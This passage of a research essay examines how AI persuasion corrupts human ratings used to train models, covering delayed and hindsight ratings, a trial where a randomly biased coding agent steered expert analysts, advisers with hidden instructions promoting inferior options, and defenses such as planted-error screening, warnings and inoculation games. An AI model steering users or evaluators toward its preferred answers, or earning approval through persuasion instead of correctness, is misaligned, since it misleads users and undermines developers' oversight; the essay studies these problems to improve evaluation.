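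The conspiracy dialogues gave people reason to think carefully, because the model answered the evidence each person had found convincing. A conspiracy theory is also a factual claim, so someone who learns that a key piece of evidence for it is false loses a reason to believe it. But a view on immigration or taxes depends partly on values and party loyalty, which stay the same after the conversation, and on news, which keeps arriving.

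The corrections in the conspiracy dialogues may also have lasted because the AI was nearly always arguing for the truth, so nothing people learned later contradicted it. This possibility matters more for evaluators because, if so, a delay would filter out false persuasion and keep the sound kind. The experiments in which AI promoted conspiracy theories could have tested this, but the researchers rightly corrected the false beliefs straight afterward, so the experiments cannot show how long such beliefs last without correction.

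### What an early verdict does to training

An evaluator's opinion of an answer may weaken over time, but the developer still has the original rating. If someone approves a wrong answer and has doubts a month later, the developer still trains the reward model on the approval.

In the earlier example, persuasion as strong as the open conversation in Kalla's experiment lowered the share of approved outputs that are good from 73% to 67%. Suppose 39% of the persuasive effect remains after a month, as in the *Science* follow-up.

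| When the developer asks | True approval rate | False approval rate | Approved outputs that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 89% | 43% | 67% |
| After a month, with nothing else forgotten | 84% | 35% | 70% |
| After a month, with a fifth of discrimination lost | 80% | 40% | 67% |

Waiting a month would undo more than half of the damage if evaluators forgot only the persuasion. But they also forget which test failed, what the source text said and why a step in the argument looked doubtful. Losing a fifth of their ability to tell good outputs from bad ones would cancel the benefit of waiting. They could reread the answer and the source, but rereading the answer would expose them to its persuasion again.

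What people correctly learn from AI can be short-lived. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people for four weeks as they judged whether items were true or false, with and without an AI's help. The AI consistently corrected their mistakes during the conversations. But their accuracy on items they judged alone, after using the AI in the same session, declined over the four weeks, and they gained no lasting skill at spotting false items unaided.

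### How users rate advice they regret

Users sometimes rate a chatbot after learning where its advice led. Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for the potential to distort what users believe, value or do. A conversation had this potential if, for example, Claude confirmed a persecution fantasy, ruled on who was right in a relationship, or wrote messages to a partner that the user sent unchanged. Claude Opus 4.5 classified the conversations, and over 95% of its ratings were within one severity level of a human's. The most common severe kind, the potential to distort beliefs, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. Potential of any kind that was at least moderate appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in fewer than 1% of those about software.

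The ratings come from the separate sample of user-rated conversations. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions received more thumbs-up than average in all three categories, and this was consistent across subjects. Users also gave high ratings after adopting a false belief, but low ones after acting against their own values.

The low ratings are partly a result of the method, because the classifier often recognized these cases from regret the user expressed in the same conversation, such as "I regretted it instantly". The ratings therefore show how people rate advice once they regret it, not how often misled people come to regret it. Someone who regrets sending a message may never reopen the chat to say so, and a developer who relies on thumbs ratings will still have the earlier approval.

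Of the 1.5 million conversations, about 720 (0.048%) showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and about 270 (0.018%) showed signs that the user had acted in ways that did not fit their values. Some of the people with false beliefs had acted on them by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages, and most still held the belief. Asking again later would probably change many verdicts among people who had come to regret what they did, but few among people who still believed what Claude had told them.

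### Waiting, showing the outcome and asking again

To train on later ratings, a developer would have to wait, show evaluators the results of each answer, ask them to rate the answer again, and replace the first rating with the new one.

Waiting, or using a system more, does little if nobody learns whether its answers were right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an AI for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the AI argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. The researchers then measured how often people followed it in the fifth.

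When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed an assistant 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without the correct answers, they followed it 38% of the time if it had always been right and 48% of the time if it had always been wrong. People's reliance on the AI started high and fell only when they saw evidence of its mistakes. Showing evaluators the outcome should therefore correct their verdict on that answer and help them judge how far to trust the next one.

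Real outcomes can take months to arrive, and a developer can't ethically let people make bad purchases in order to collect ratings. Liang and colleagues replaced real outcomes with simulated ones. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a language model predicts what the user will do after the conversation and what will come of it, and the evaluator rates the conversation after seeing the prediction. The difference from ordinary training is whose expectations determine the reward:

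immediate rating ≈ value of the outcome that the evaluator expects after reading the answer

hindsight rating ≈ value of the outcome that the simulation produces

An answer can raise the evaluator's expectations by exaggerating, but it can't raise the simulation's predictions this way if the developer leaves the conversation out of the simulating model's input. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation removes the incentive to mislead, because its errors do not depend on what the AI told the user. This is right about exaggeration, but the AI could still earn reward by steering users toward choices whose outcomes the simulation overestimates, so the method still depends on how good the simulation is.

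Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models as advisers on shopping, restaurants and courses, using 10,000 comparisons per topic from a larger Llama model that played the user. They then tested two versions of the shopping adviser on 200 people, who had to find a product that met a requirement, such as 8K resolution, without seeing the products' features. Participants rated the adviser, learned whether any purchase met the requirement, rated the adviser again, and chose whether to return the purchase. The table also gives the real value of their decisions, which was −1 for a purchase that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, with more points for a lower price.

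| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were not detectably different for the two advisers. They correlated clearly with the real value of the decisions for the adviser trained on hindsight, but had no detectable correlation for the one trained on immediate ratings. Training on hindsight improved the advice and also made early approval of it more informative about quality.

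The benefit extended beyond shopping. Both models had trained only on shopping conversations, but on a set of tests for invented facts, the average score of the model trained on hindsight rose from 0.44 to 0.50, while the score of the model trained on immediate ratings fell to 0.43.

This is the best evidence that the timing of a rating can matter more than the number of ratings. But shopping suits the method unusually well, because a television's feature list shows whether it meets a requirement. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that develop over many steps.

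### When the later verdict is no better

Outcomes depend on luck as well as advice. Suppose one adviser's recommendations work out 70% of the time and another's 50% of the time. If a developer compares one outcome from each, the better adviser comes out ahead in 35% of cases, the worse one in 15%, and they tie in the rest. If a coin flip settles ties, the developer picks the better adviser only 60% of the time, less often than with the immediate ratings in the earlier example with strong persuasion (68%). About 19 such comparisons would raise the figure to 90%, because luck averages out. Collecting more immediate ratings doesn't correct for an exaggeration that fools most evaluators, so delayed ratings are more useful to a developer who can collect many of them.

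The other things that happen in the meantime are harder to deal with than luck. Over several months a person reads the news, talks to friends and perhaps asks another chatbot the same question. Hackenburg and colleagues could attribute 1.9 points of a lasting change to the AI only because they had a control group and thousands of conversations. A developer who asks one user about one answer can't tell what changed the user's mind. Many of those users won't reply, and those with strong feelings about the outcome are probably the most likely to.

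Waiting to ask evaluators also slows training. Cursor adjusts its coding agent in cycles of about five hours, so it could release more than 140 versions in a month, and a verdict from a month ago would apply to a model that no longer exists. But the company already collects one kind of later verdict by tracking how much of the agent's code users keep.

A developer could supplement immediate ratings by asking a small random sample of users to rate a conversation again once its outcome is known, then measuring how far the ratings fall. About 25 later ratings of each model would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in the shopping study. Collecting more immediate ratings would not have helped in that study, since the worse adviser scored slightly higher on those. The developer could also compare the fall across kinds of answer and give immediate ratings less weight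 where they are most inflated.

All of this depends on evaluators eventually discovering the truth, as they do when a program crashes or a television turns out to have the wrong resolution. But someone who has accepted a slanted account of a court case, or a wrong explanation of why a company failed, may never encounter anything that contradicts it. If so, their second rating will be as sincere and favorable as the first, however long the developer waits.

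## Which evaluators are harder to persuade

Asking evaluators again later does not help when nobody ever finds out that an answer was wrong. The developer then needs a better verdict the first time, and can get one by choosing evaluators who are harder to persuade. To do that, the developer needs a trait or test that identifies them before they start work.

### Traits that predict who changes their mind

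Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with expert human persuaders and split participants by 14 demographic, political and psychological characteristics, which produced 49 groups. AI's lead was statistically significant in 45 of them, and in those groups it ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points. After correcting for multiple tests, the size of the lead varied reliably with only two of the 14 characteristics.

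AI's lead varied with how much people agreed with the position before the conversation. It was 8.7 points among people who agreed relatively little (the 25th percentile) and 3.7 points among people who agreed more (the 75th). Knowledge of the issue mattered less, with a lead of 7.0 points among less informed people and 5.4 among better informed ones.

But AI's lead over human persuaders doesn't show how easily AI persuades people. Suppose AI moves one group by 14 points and human persuaders move it by 7, while in a second group the figures are 9 and 2. The lead is 7 points in both groups, although the second is much harder to persuade. The lead could also shrink among informed people because they listen more to human experts, even if AI moves them just as far.

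If we assume that knowledge weakens AI and human persuaders in the same proportion, AI's average effect of 13.9 points would be roughly 16 points among less informed people and 12 among better informed ones. Knowledge would then make evaluators harder to persuade, but AI would still substantially shift the views of those who knew the subject fairly well.

Differences in persuasion by initial opinion don't help in choosing evaluators. Someone who starts at 85 on a 100-point scale can rise by at most 15 points, so people who already agree look resistant because they have little room to move. They would also be the most inclined to approve in a rating task. A developer who selected the people whose opinions a model changed least could end up with a panel that already agreed with the model.

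In the 2024 conspiracy dialogues, strong commitment to a belief predicted resistance to persuasion better than distrust of AI did. People who called their theory extremely important to their worldview moved by 5.8 points, less than half the average. But this kind of resistance is undesirable in an evaluator because it comes from refusing to give up a belief.

Reflective thinking, the habit of checking a first impression before acting on it, should help evaluators resist weak arguments. But AI persuades largely by supplying evidence, and a long list of plausible facts may sway someone who weighs it carefully more than someone who barely reads it. The case for choosing evaluators by thinking style rests more on theory than on empirical results.

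### Fifty analysts and an agent with random preferences

People who hand work to an AI agent usually assume that the expert still makes the decisions that matter, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in a randomized trial with professional data analysts who specialize in causal inference, which means estimating effects from non-experimental data.

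Of the 61 analysts in the trial, 50 used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 11 chose to work without AI. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese article about the trial, describes the 50 as fluent in Python or R. They had all passed a test on causal inference, and 90% rated themselves proficient or expert.

The analysts' client was a fictional farming cooperative with a voluntary advisory service that about 40% of its members had joined. The board wanted to know whether to expand or discontinue the service. It would expand the service if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, but it had not defined productivity. Each analyst had to make four choices, and each choice could shift the estimated gain by several percentage points.

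| Decision | One defensible option | The other |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method | Compare changes before and after farms joined | Compare farms directly and adjust for their differences |
| Farms to assess | Those that joined | The full membership |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Bigger producers count more |
| Final recommendation | Expand the service | Discontinue it |

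For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor. Its instructions were to make an honest case for that option, not to alter the data, and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about these instructions.

They chose the agent's option 86% of the time across the four analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. Analysts were therefore about 72 percentage points more likely to pick an option when their agent favored it than when it favored the alternative (86% versus 14%). By the earlier measure, an analyst's choice gave about 0.42 bits of information about the result of the coin flip, while the evaluators who approve 80% of good outputs and 30% of bad ones give only 0.19 bits about quality.

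The agent's preference had a much weaker direct effect on the final recommendation. It raised the share of analysts who gave the favored recommendation by 17 points, but this was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The preference also seemed to make analysts 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that their own estimate did not support, but this could be chance too.

However, the four earlier coin flips had already settled much of the outcome. In an exploratory analysis, they predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or discontinue. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time, so in a sample of 50 people the flips added at most about ten correct predictions. The agent had already influenced the choices behind each analyst's estimate, and an analyst whose estimate came out well above 4% had a reason to recommend expansion whatever the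 agent preferred at that point.

The agent persuaded without deceiving anyone. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article, notes that the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. In 77% of decisions, it stated its preference before the analyst had taken a side, and in 39% the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. Having an opinion did not protect analysts much. Those who had taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

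When the analysts later justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Wright (2026) reports in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* that six participants guessed the study was about AI's influence on decisions, but none suspected a coin flip.

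Both options were defensible every time, so following the agent was not a mistake. A busy professional may reasonably accept a colleague's suggestion on a question that could go either way, and it is unclear from the trial whether the analysts were convinced or just went along. The trial used one task with synthetic data and an agent that was instructed to take sides. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

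The agent also seems to have improved the work. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese article, reports that 6 of the 11 people who worked without AI (55%) made serious errors of method or code, compared with 3 of the 50 who used it (6%). The analysts chose whether to use AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the comparison suggests that an agent can reduce errors while making it harder to tell what the analyst would have decided alone.

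Experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, but the trial was too small to rule out moderate differences. Comparing two halves of the 50 analysts, with 100 analytical decisions per group, would miss a gap of 10 percentage points, such as 81% against 91%, nearly half the time, even if every decision were independent. Very experienced analysts might follow an agent somewhat less often, but the trial gives no reason to expect them to ignore it.

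### What expertise protects against

Expertise helped in a study where some of the work was plainly wrong. Iqbal (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, had 20 professionals with varying knowledge of data science think aloud as they worked on a company's hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and examined what the agent had done, but finished less of the test. With 20 participants, the study is better evidence of how experts work than of how much they gain from working that way.

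Anthropic's analysts were experts in the method but newcomers to farming. Wright suggests that experienced farmers or board members might have been less willing to follow the agent. That seems plausible for questions on which a farmer probably has a settled view, such as whether yield per hectare matters more than yield per dollar. In Claude Code usage data, Anthropic found that subject knowledge predicted success better than coding skill did, and that experts recovered more easily from errors and misunderstandings. But experts may also bring different tasks to the agent, and observational data cannot separate the effect of those tasks from the effect of expertise.

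These findings make sense if expertise helps people find errors but protects their judgment much less when there is no error to find. Quiz takers also learned to discount Claude after it argued for answers they knew were wrong. A developer who wants to check whether a legal citation exists should therefore hire lawyers. Lawyers will be less of a safeguard when the question is which of two reasonable strategies a client should follow, especially if they see the model's argument before they have thought about the question themselves.

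Experts are also scarce, so developers have to decide where to use them. Experts probably help most with answers that they can check and an ordinary evaluator cannot. They add little on answers that anyone can check, and on pure judgment calls they may add less than one would expect from their fee.

### Screening with planted errors

Since personal traits predict so little, a developer can test evaluators directly by mixing known good and bad outputs into their work. The table shows three invented evaluators, with half of the outputs assumed to be good.

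| Evaluator | True approval rate | False approval rate | Errors caught | d′ | Approved outputs that are good | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 95% | 60% | 40% | 1.39 | 61% | 0.14 bits |
| Skeptical | 40% | 5% | 95% | 1.39 | 89% | 0.14 bits |
| Discerning | 85% | 15% | 85% | 2.07 | 85% | 0.39 bits |

The skeptical evaluator would score highest on a test containing only outputs with planted errors, but tells good work from bad no better than the trusting evaluator and rejects 60% of the good outputs. In a paired comparison, where leniency doesn't matter, the skeptical and trusting evaluators would each pick the better response about 84% of the time, and the discerning evaluator would do so about 93% of the time.

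The skeptic's one advantage is that their approvals are right slightly more often than the discerning evaluator's. Someone deciding whether to let an agent's code into a hospital system might accept many needless rejections to make approvals slightly more reliable. The discerning evaluator is much more useful for training, because both approvals and rejections shape the model.

Telling such people apart takes many planted outputs. With 20 good and 20 bad ones, the standard error of the discerning evaluator's d′ is about 0.5, so the 0.7 gap between that evaluator and the other two could easily be luck. With 100 of each, the standard error falls to about 0.2, but testing takes ten hours at three minutes per output. Planting a few items in each day's work is therefore more practical than testing evaluators before they start. The top scorers will probably do slightly worse afterward, because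 some of them were lucky.

The planted errors need to resemble the ones evaluators will meet. An obviously wrong sum tests whether someone is paying attention, but testing resistance to persuasion requires errors that a current model made, along with its explanation of why it was right. If half the evaluators see each answer with the explanation and half without it, the developer can also measure how much the explanation raises approval of right and wrong answers. Evaluators who approve wrong answers with or without the explanation lack knowledge, while those who approve them only with the explanation are easy to persuade.

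Asking people whether the AI influenced them doesn't work, although it would be much easier. In Anthropic's trial, the analysts who always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendations as everyone else. Turner (2026) concludes in *AI advice and expert judgment* that people's own reports of how much they relied on AI give an incomplete picture of its influence.

Asking people whether the AI was helpful isn't enough either. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people consulted an AI adviser about everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each decision had one option designed to be best and three inferior ones. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option, and some of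 these also used established influence tactics. Advisers with the hidden instruction raised the odds that people would prefer the inferior option roughly five- to eightfold.

In the financial decisions, 97.5% of participants called the neutral adviser helpful, compared with 86.8% and 78.9% for the two kinds of misaligned adviser. If half the advisers were neutral and half were the better-liked misaligned kind, only 53% of those called helpful would be neutral. In the emotional decisions, 86.5% called the better-liked misaligned kind helpful and 87.2% called the neutral adviser helpful, so a helpful rating was almost no evidence of which of the two an adviser was.

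A developer can test how easily evaluators are persuaded on judgment calls, which have no known right answer, by copying the method of Anthropic's trial. The developer would randomly assign an agent's preference on many questions with two defensible answers and count how often each evaluator agreed with it. Someone the agent doesn't influence would agree about half the time. Four questions are too few, because a person who follows the agent 86% of the time would still disagree at least once in 45% of four-question tests. With 20 questions, counting anyone who agrees at least 14 times as influenced would correctly classify both uninfluenced evaluators and those who follow the agent 86% of the time in about 95% of cases. The method misleads evaluators about what the agent is doing, so the developer would owe them an explanation afterward.

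### Who the selected evaluators represent

Selecting evaluators who are hard to persuade makes them less like the people who will use the model. This does no harm when they are checking whether a program runs. But developers also use approval to learn whether an explanation is clear, a joke is funny or a reply to a grieving user is kind. On these questions the evaluators stand in for users, and a panel of discerning specialists may prefer answers that most users would find dense or cold.

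Even an unscreened panel is not a random sample of the public, because its members signed up for this kind of work. Weighting can restore some of the balance. Suppose older people make up 30% of a model's users but only 10 of the 100 evaluators who passed the screening. The developer could count each older evaluator's verdict three times and scale the others down to make up the remaining 70%. The 100 weighted verdicts would then be only about as informative as 69 unweighted ones. Weighting also assumes that the older people who passed the screening have the same tastes as those who failed it, which is doubtful when the screening selects for knowledge or caution.

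It is probably better to have screened evaluators and subject experts judge whether an answer is correct, and a broad sample of users judge whether it is clear and pleasant to read. The developer can then train on both judgments, with a rule that pleasantness never makes up for an error. Otherwise, high ratings from users could offset the experts' low ratings of a wrong answer.

### Errors that evaluators share

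A developer who cannot find discerning evaluators can hire more ordinary ones and average their scores. Averaging reduces individual noise but not shared mistakes, so it helps less when the evaluators' errors are more strongly correlated.

Suppose each evaluator's score is the true quality of an output plus an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two evaluators have a correlation of c. The average of n scores then has an error variance of

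(1/n²) × [nσ² + n(n − 1)cσ²] = cσ² + (1 − c)σ²/n

The bracket adds the n individual variances and the n(n − 1) covariances between different evaluators. Only the last term of the result shrinks as n grows. For c = 0.3 and n = 10, the variance is 0.3σ² + 0.07σ² = 0.37σ², compared with 0.10σ² for ten independent evaluators.

| Evaluators | Error variance if independent | Error variance if c = 0.3 | Independent evaluators worth the same |
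|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00σ² | 1.00σ² | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.33σ² | 0.53σ² | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0.10σ² | 0.37σ² | 2.7 |
| 100 | 0.01σ² | 0.31σ² | 3.3 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.30σ² | 3.3 |

Ten evaluators with this correlation are worth fewer than three independent ones, and hiring 90 more adds little.

In the earlier score model, where approval is quality plus persuasiveness plus individual noise, c is persuasiveness's share of the error. Persuasion raises c because a convincing wrong answer misleads many people in the same direction. The value of c is 0.33 when persuasiveness varies little and 0.8 when it varies a lot. Majority voting can make an error more likely to be approved. If an error has a 60% chance of fooling each evaluator, a majority of 11 will approve it about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time.

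Evaluators who use the same AI model also share its preferences. KIberblick reports that when the agent in Anthropic's trial had no instructions to favor anything, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Suppose several analysts' agents share a preference that is equally likely to favor either of two options, and each analyst follows it 86% of the time. If nothing else makes the analysts agree, their choices have a correlation of (2 × 0.86 − 1)², or 0.52. Ten of them would count as about 1.8 independent analysts, and adding more would never bring the total to two. Herdagdelen and colleagues warn that an apparent consensus among such analysts may reflect the model's assumptions more than independent judgment.

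Planted errors can show which evaluators make the same mistakes. A developer can then choose a panel whose members make different mistakes, and have some of them work without AI or with another company's model. These people may be less accurate individually, as the 11 analysts without AI seem to have been, but they can still be worth including. If evaluators' errors have a correlation of 0.52, the average of ten evaluators has an error variance of 0.57σ². Adding ten more of the same kind would reduce it to 0.54σ². Instead adding one independent evaluator with twice their individual error variance, given about a fifth of the total weight, would reduce it to 0.44σ².

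## Warnings, prior practice and AI labels as protection for evaluators

Choosing evaluators who resist persuasion shrinks the pool and makes it less like the public. A developer can also try to protect ordinary evaluators by warning them, letting them practice against misleading arguments, or telling them that an AI wrote what they are reading. Researchers have tested all three, but mostly on people whose opinions a message was trying to change, and they often counted any drop in persuasion as a success. But a useful defense lowers the false approval rate and leaves the true approval rate about where it was. If both rates fall, the defense may only have made people stricter.

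### Forewarning

Forewarning means telling people, before they see a message, that someone will try to persuade them or may be biased. Psychologists have studied it since the 1960s. William Benoit's 1998 analysis of 12 studies found that warned people were less persuaded. The average correlation was 0.18, so the warning explained about 3% of the variation in persuasion. In *Forewarned and Forearmed* (2003), Wood and Quinn combined a larger set of studies to find out when warnings have this effect.

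Warned people resist persuasion in two main ways. If they care about the topic, they think of reasons for their own view and objections to the other one, before and while they read. They may also resent the pressure and reject the message without thinking much about its content. Warnings can backfire temporarily. On topics that mattered little to them, people who expected a persuasive message moved toward its position before it arrived, perhaps to avoid feeling gullible when it persuaded them. This shift did not seem to last once they had received the message.

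Neither arguing back nor resentment is quite what an evaluator needs. People argue back from a view they already hold, and someone judging whether a contract summary is complete usually has none. Resentment makes people resist good answers as well as bad ones. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* discusses three reasons people resist: a threat to their freedom, reluctance to change, and concern about deception. Only concern about deception gives an evaluator a reason to check whether the answer is right.

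The best recent evidence comes from *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026). The study recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1 tried to talk each person out of one such belief over three rounds of messages. Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw only a waiting screen. Another quarter read an even-handed notice that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts, and that people should treat them as helpful tools, not as definitive sources.

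The other half read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the political party they opposed. Half of this group also saw true information about the political donations and statements of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a leading politician from that party.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the shorter partisan warning and by 0.86 after the longer one, so the warnings cut persuasion by 23% and 28% (confidence interval 16% to 40%), respectively. The even-handed notice had no detectable effect. People who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more but were not clearly more dismissive, which suggests that they were thinking of objections and not just ignoring the AI.

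The result is less encouraging for developers than the 28% figure makes it look. The notice that had no effect resembles the disclaimers chatbots often carry. The warnings that worked told people that the AI sided with their political opponents, and there is no obvious equivalent for someone reviewing code or a travel plan.

The AI was also arguing for the expert consensus and had been told not to invent evidence. The share of people who completely abandoned the mistaken belief fell from 34.4% without a warning to 22.1% with the strongest one. If abandoning the belief counts as approving a good argument, the strongest warning eliminated more than a third of the true approvals. DiGiuseppe and Robison did not have the AI argue for the mistaken beliefs, so nobody knows whether the warning would have reduced false persuasion more than it reduced true persuasion. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions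 Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) discusses a 2020 experiment by Clayton and colleagues in which a general warning about misleading information lowered belief in both true and false social media headlines.

### A warning that only makes people stricter

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that half of all outputs are good and persuasion has led evaluators to approve 90% of the good outputs and 60% of the bad ones. A warning then makes them stricter about everything without changing how well they tell good from bad, so d′ stays at 1.03. If they now approve 80% of good outputs, the z-score of that rate has dropped by 0.44, from 1.28 to 0.84. The z-score for bad outputs drops by the same amount, from 0.25 to −0.19, which means they now approve 43% of bad outputs.

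| Evaluators | True approval rate | False approval rate | Approved outputs that are good | Rejected outputs that are bad | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 90% | 60% | 60% | 80% | 0.09 bits |
| Warning that makes them stricter | 80% | 43% | 65% | 74% | 0.11 bits |
| Warning that helps them find errors | 90% | 43% | 68% | 85% | 0.19 bits |

False approvals fall by 17 points in both the second and third rows, so a developer who looked only at bad outputs would see the same improvement in each. But the stricter evaluators' verdicts are hardly more informative than before. The developer could have gotten the same benefit without a warning by asking for scores and counting only the higher ones as approvals. This kind of warning would not change paired comparisons.

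Strictness also has a larger downside when most outputs are good. If 90 in 100 are good, the warned evaluators in the second row reject nine more good outputs than before and catch about two more bad ones.

Warnings could still help evaluators tell good outputs from bad ones if they lead evaluators to look for objections, and if objections to bad outputs are easier to find than objections to good ones. This is plausible when the evaluator has the source text or can run the code. This suggests that a warning should name a likely fault and where to look for it, for example that the model's contract summaries often leave out exceptions. A warning like "This answer may be biased" gives evaluators nothing to check. Evaluators also need enough time to find objections.

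### Inoculation

In the 1960s the psychologist William McGuire proposed that people could build resistance to persuasion much as they build resistance to disease through a vaccine. He exposed them to weakened arguments against something they believed, so that they could better withstand strong ones later. Researchers have since extended the idea from defending one belief to recognizing misleading techniques in general. The best-known version is *Bad News*, a free browser game that more than a million people have played. Players play someone spreading misinformation and win followers by using six techniques, including emotional language, impersonation and conspiracy theories.

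In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) adapted this approach to AI by having people play a language model in training. Players predicted the next word of a text, imitated example answers, and then chose between two acceptable responses to earn a reward. The examples included persuasive and manipulative messages. The game takes about 15 minutes. A control group watched a video on the history of AI instead.

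Each of the 274 participants then interacted with one of three AI agents. One asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children, one tried to get money by any means for no particular cause, and one helped people book a hotel while promoting certain choices. Participants knew they would not actually pay anything. Those who had played the game had 42% lower odds of doing what the agent wanted. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 1% to 66%.

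Success rates were lower among players in all three scenarios, including the charity appeal. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the game seems to build general resistance to both manipulation and legitimate persuasion. They see some signs of better judgment, because among people who agreed to pay, players gave the charity more than the control group did (about $72 compared with $63) and gave the manipulative agent less ($43 compared with $61). These averages cover only the people whom the agent persuaded, so the differences could easily reflect who was persuaded rather than better judgment.

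In the hotel scenario, players chose the promoted hotel less often than the control group, but they rated the agent as more truthful, more socially responsible and more persuasive. This should concern developers who collect ratings, because training evaluators this way might make them harder to influence but also more generous with approvals. It is unclear why the game worked. It raised participants' scores on a questionnaire about understanding AI, but those scores did not predict who resisted.

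### Better judgment or general distrust?

Most early studies of the game *Bad News* asked people to rate how reliable news items were before and after playing. They used many more fake items than true ones, in some cases 18 fake and three true, and several left the true items out of their main analysis. If players rated the fake items as less reliable afterward, the researchers concluded that the game had worked. Players who had come to distrust everything would have produced the same result.

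Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalyzed five of these studies, which covered *Bad News* and a similar game called *Go Viral!*. They treated each point on the rating scale in turn as the cutoff for calling an item true, and plotted the share of true items above it against the share of fake items above it. The area under the resulting curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen fake one, which is the same quantity as the chance of picking the better response in a paired comparison.

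Across five studies of games that teach people to spot misinformation, playing did not make people better at telling true items from fake ones when the two sets were comparable. Players became more inclined to call any item false, mostly when the headlines were ambiguous. After people played *Bad News*, the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well they tell true from fake, rose from 0.75 to 0.78 for one set of headlines and from 0.83 to 0.84 for another, and both increases could be due to chance. In one experiment players were still more inclined to call items false 13 weeks later, while in another the effect had disappeared after nine weeks.

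Four student teams at the University of Victoria then repeated the experiment with more true items. Graham, Skov and colleagues report in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (2023) that, among the 353 participants, those who played the game lowered their ratings of false tweets by 0.58 standard deviations and of true tweets by 0.51.

Supporters of inoculation have replied with a larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which applied the same kind of method to 33 experiments with 37,025 people. They found that games and videos consistently improved discrimination without making people more skeptical overall. The psychologist Tom Stafford finds this fairly convincing, but he points out in *Helping people spot misinformation* that all the experiments came from the same extended research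 group. If they share a flaw, such as fake items that are unrealistically easy to recognize, adding more of them does not remove it.

Other evidence is less favorable. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* combined 30 experiments with 30,530 people and found that inoculation and media literacy training made people stricter but no better at telling true from false. In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham followed up an Indian study that had found an unusually large gain in this ability. Everyone in the original study saw the same headlines before playing the game and a different set afterward, so the second set may have been easier. When the follow-up varied the order of the two sets among 150 Indian participants, the gain disappeared.

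It seems likely that these games mostly make people stricter and improve discrimination only slightly, if at all. Even if Simchon and colleagues are right, the benefit may not carry over to evaluators, because the games teach people to notice outrage and polarizing language, and a wrong answer from an AI system is usually calm and well organized. The course for intelligence analysts described earlier did improve discrimination, but it taught them to spot faults in AI-generated images, which often look different from real photographs.

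Practice on outputs from the model under evaluation would be more relevant, but further training of the model may undo the benefit. If evaluators learn to reject answers that show a certain sign of error, the model gets more approval by dropping the sign, and it may keep the error. Developers would therefore have to update the practice material with each version of the model.

A game can also make people overconfident in their judgment. *Good News about Bad News* reported that playing increased people's confidence as well as their resistance to fake news. The later reanalysis of that study's data found that players became clearly stricter but not significantly better at telling real news from fake. A developer who gives more weight to confident evaluators could therefore favor those the game had made overconfident.

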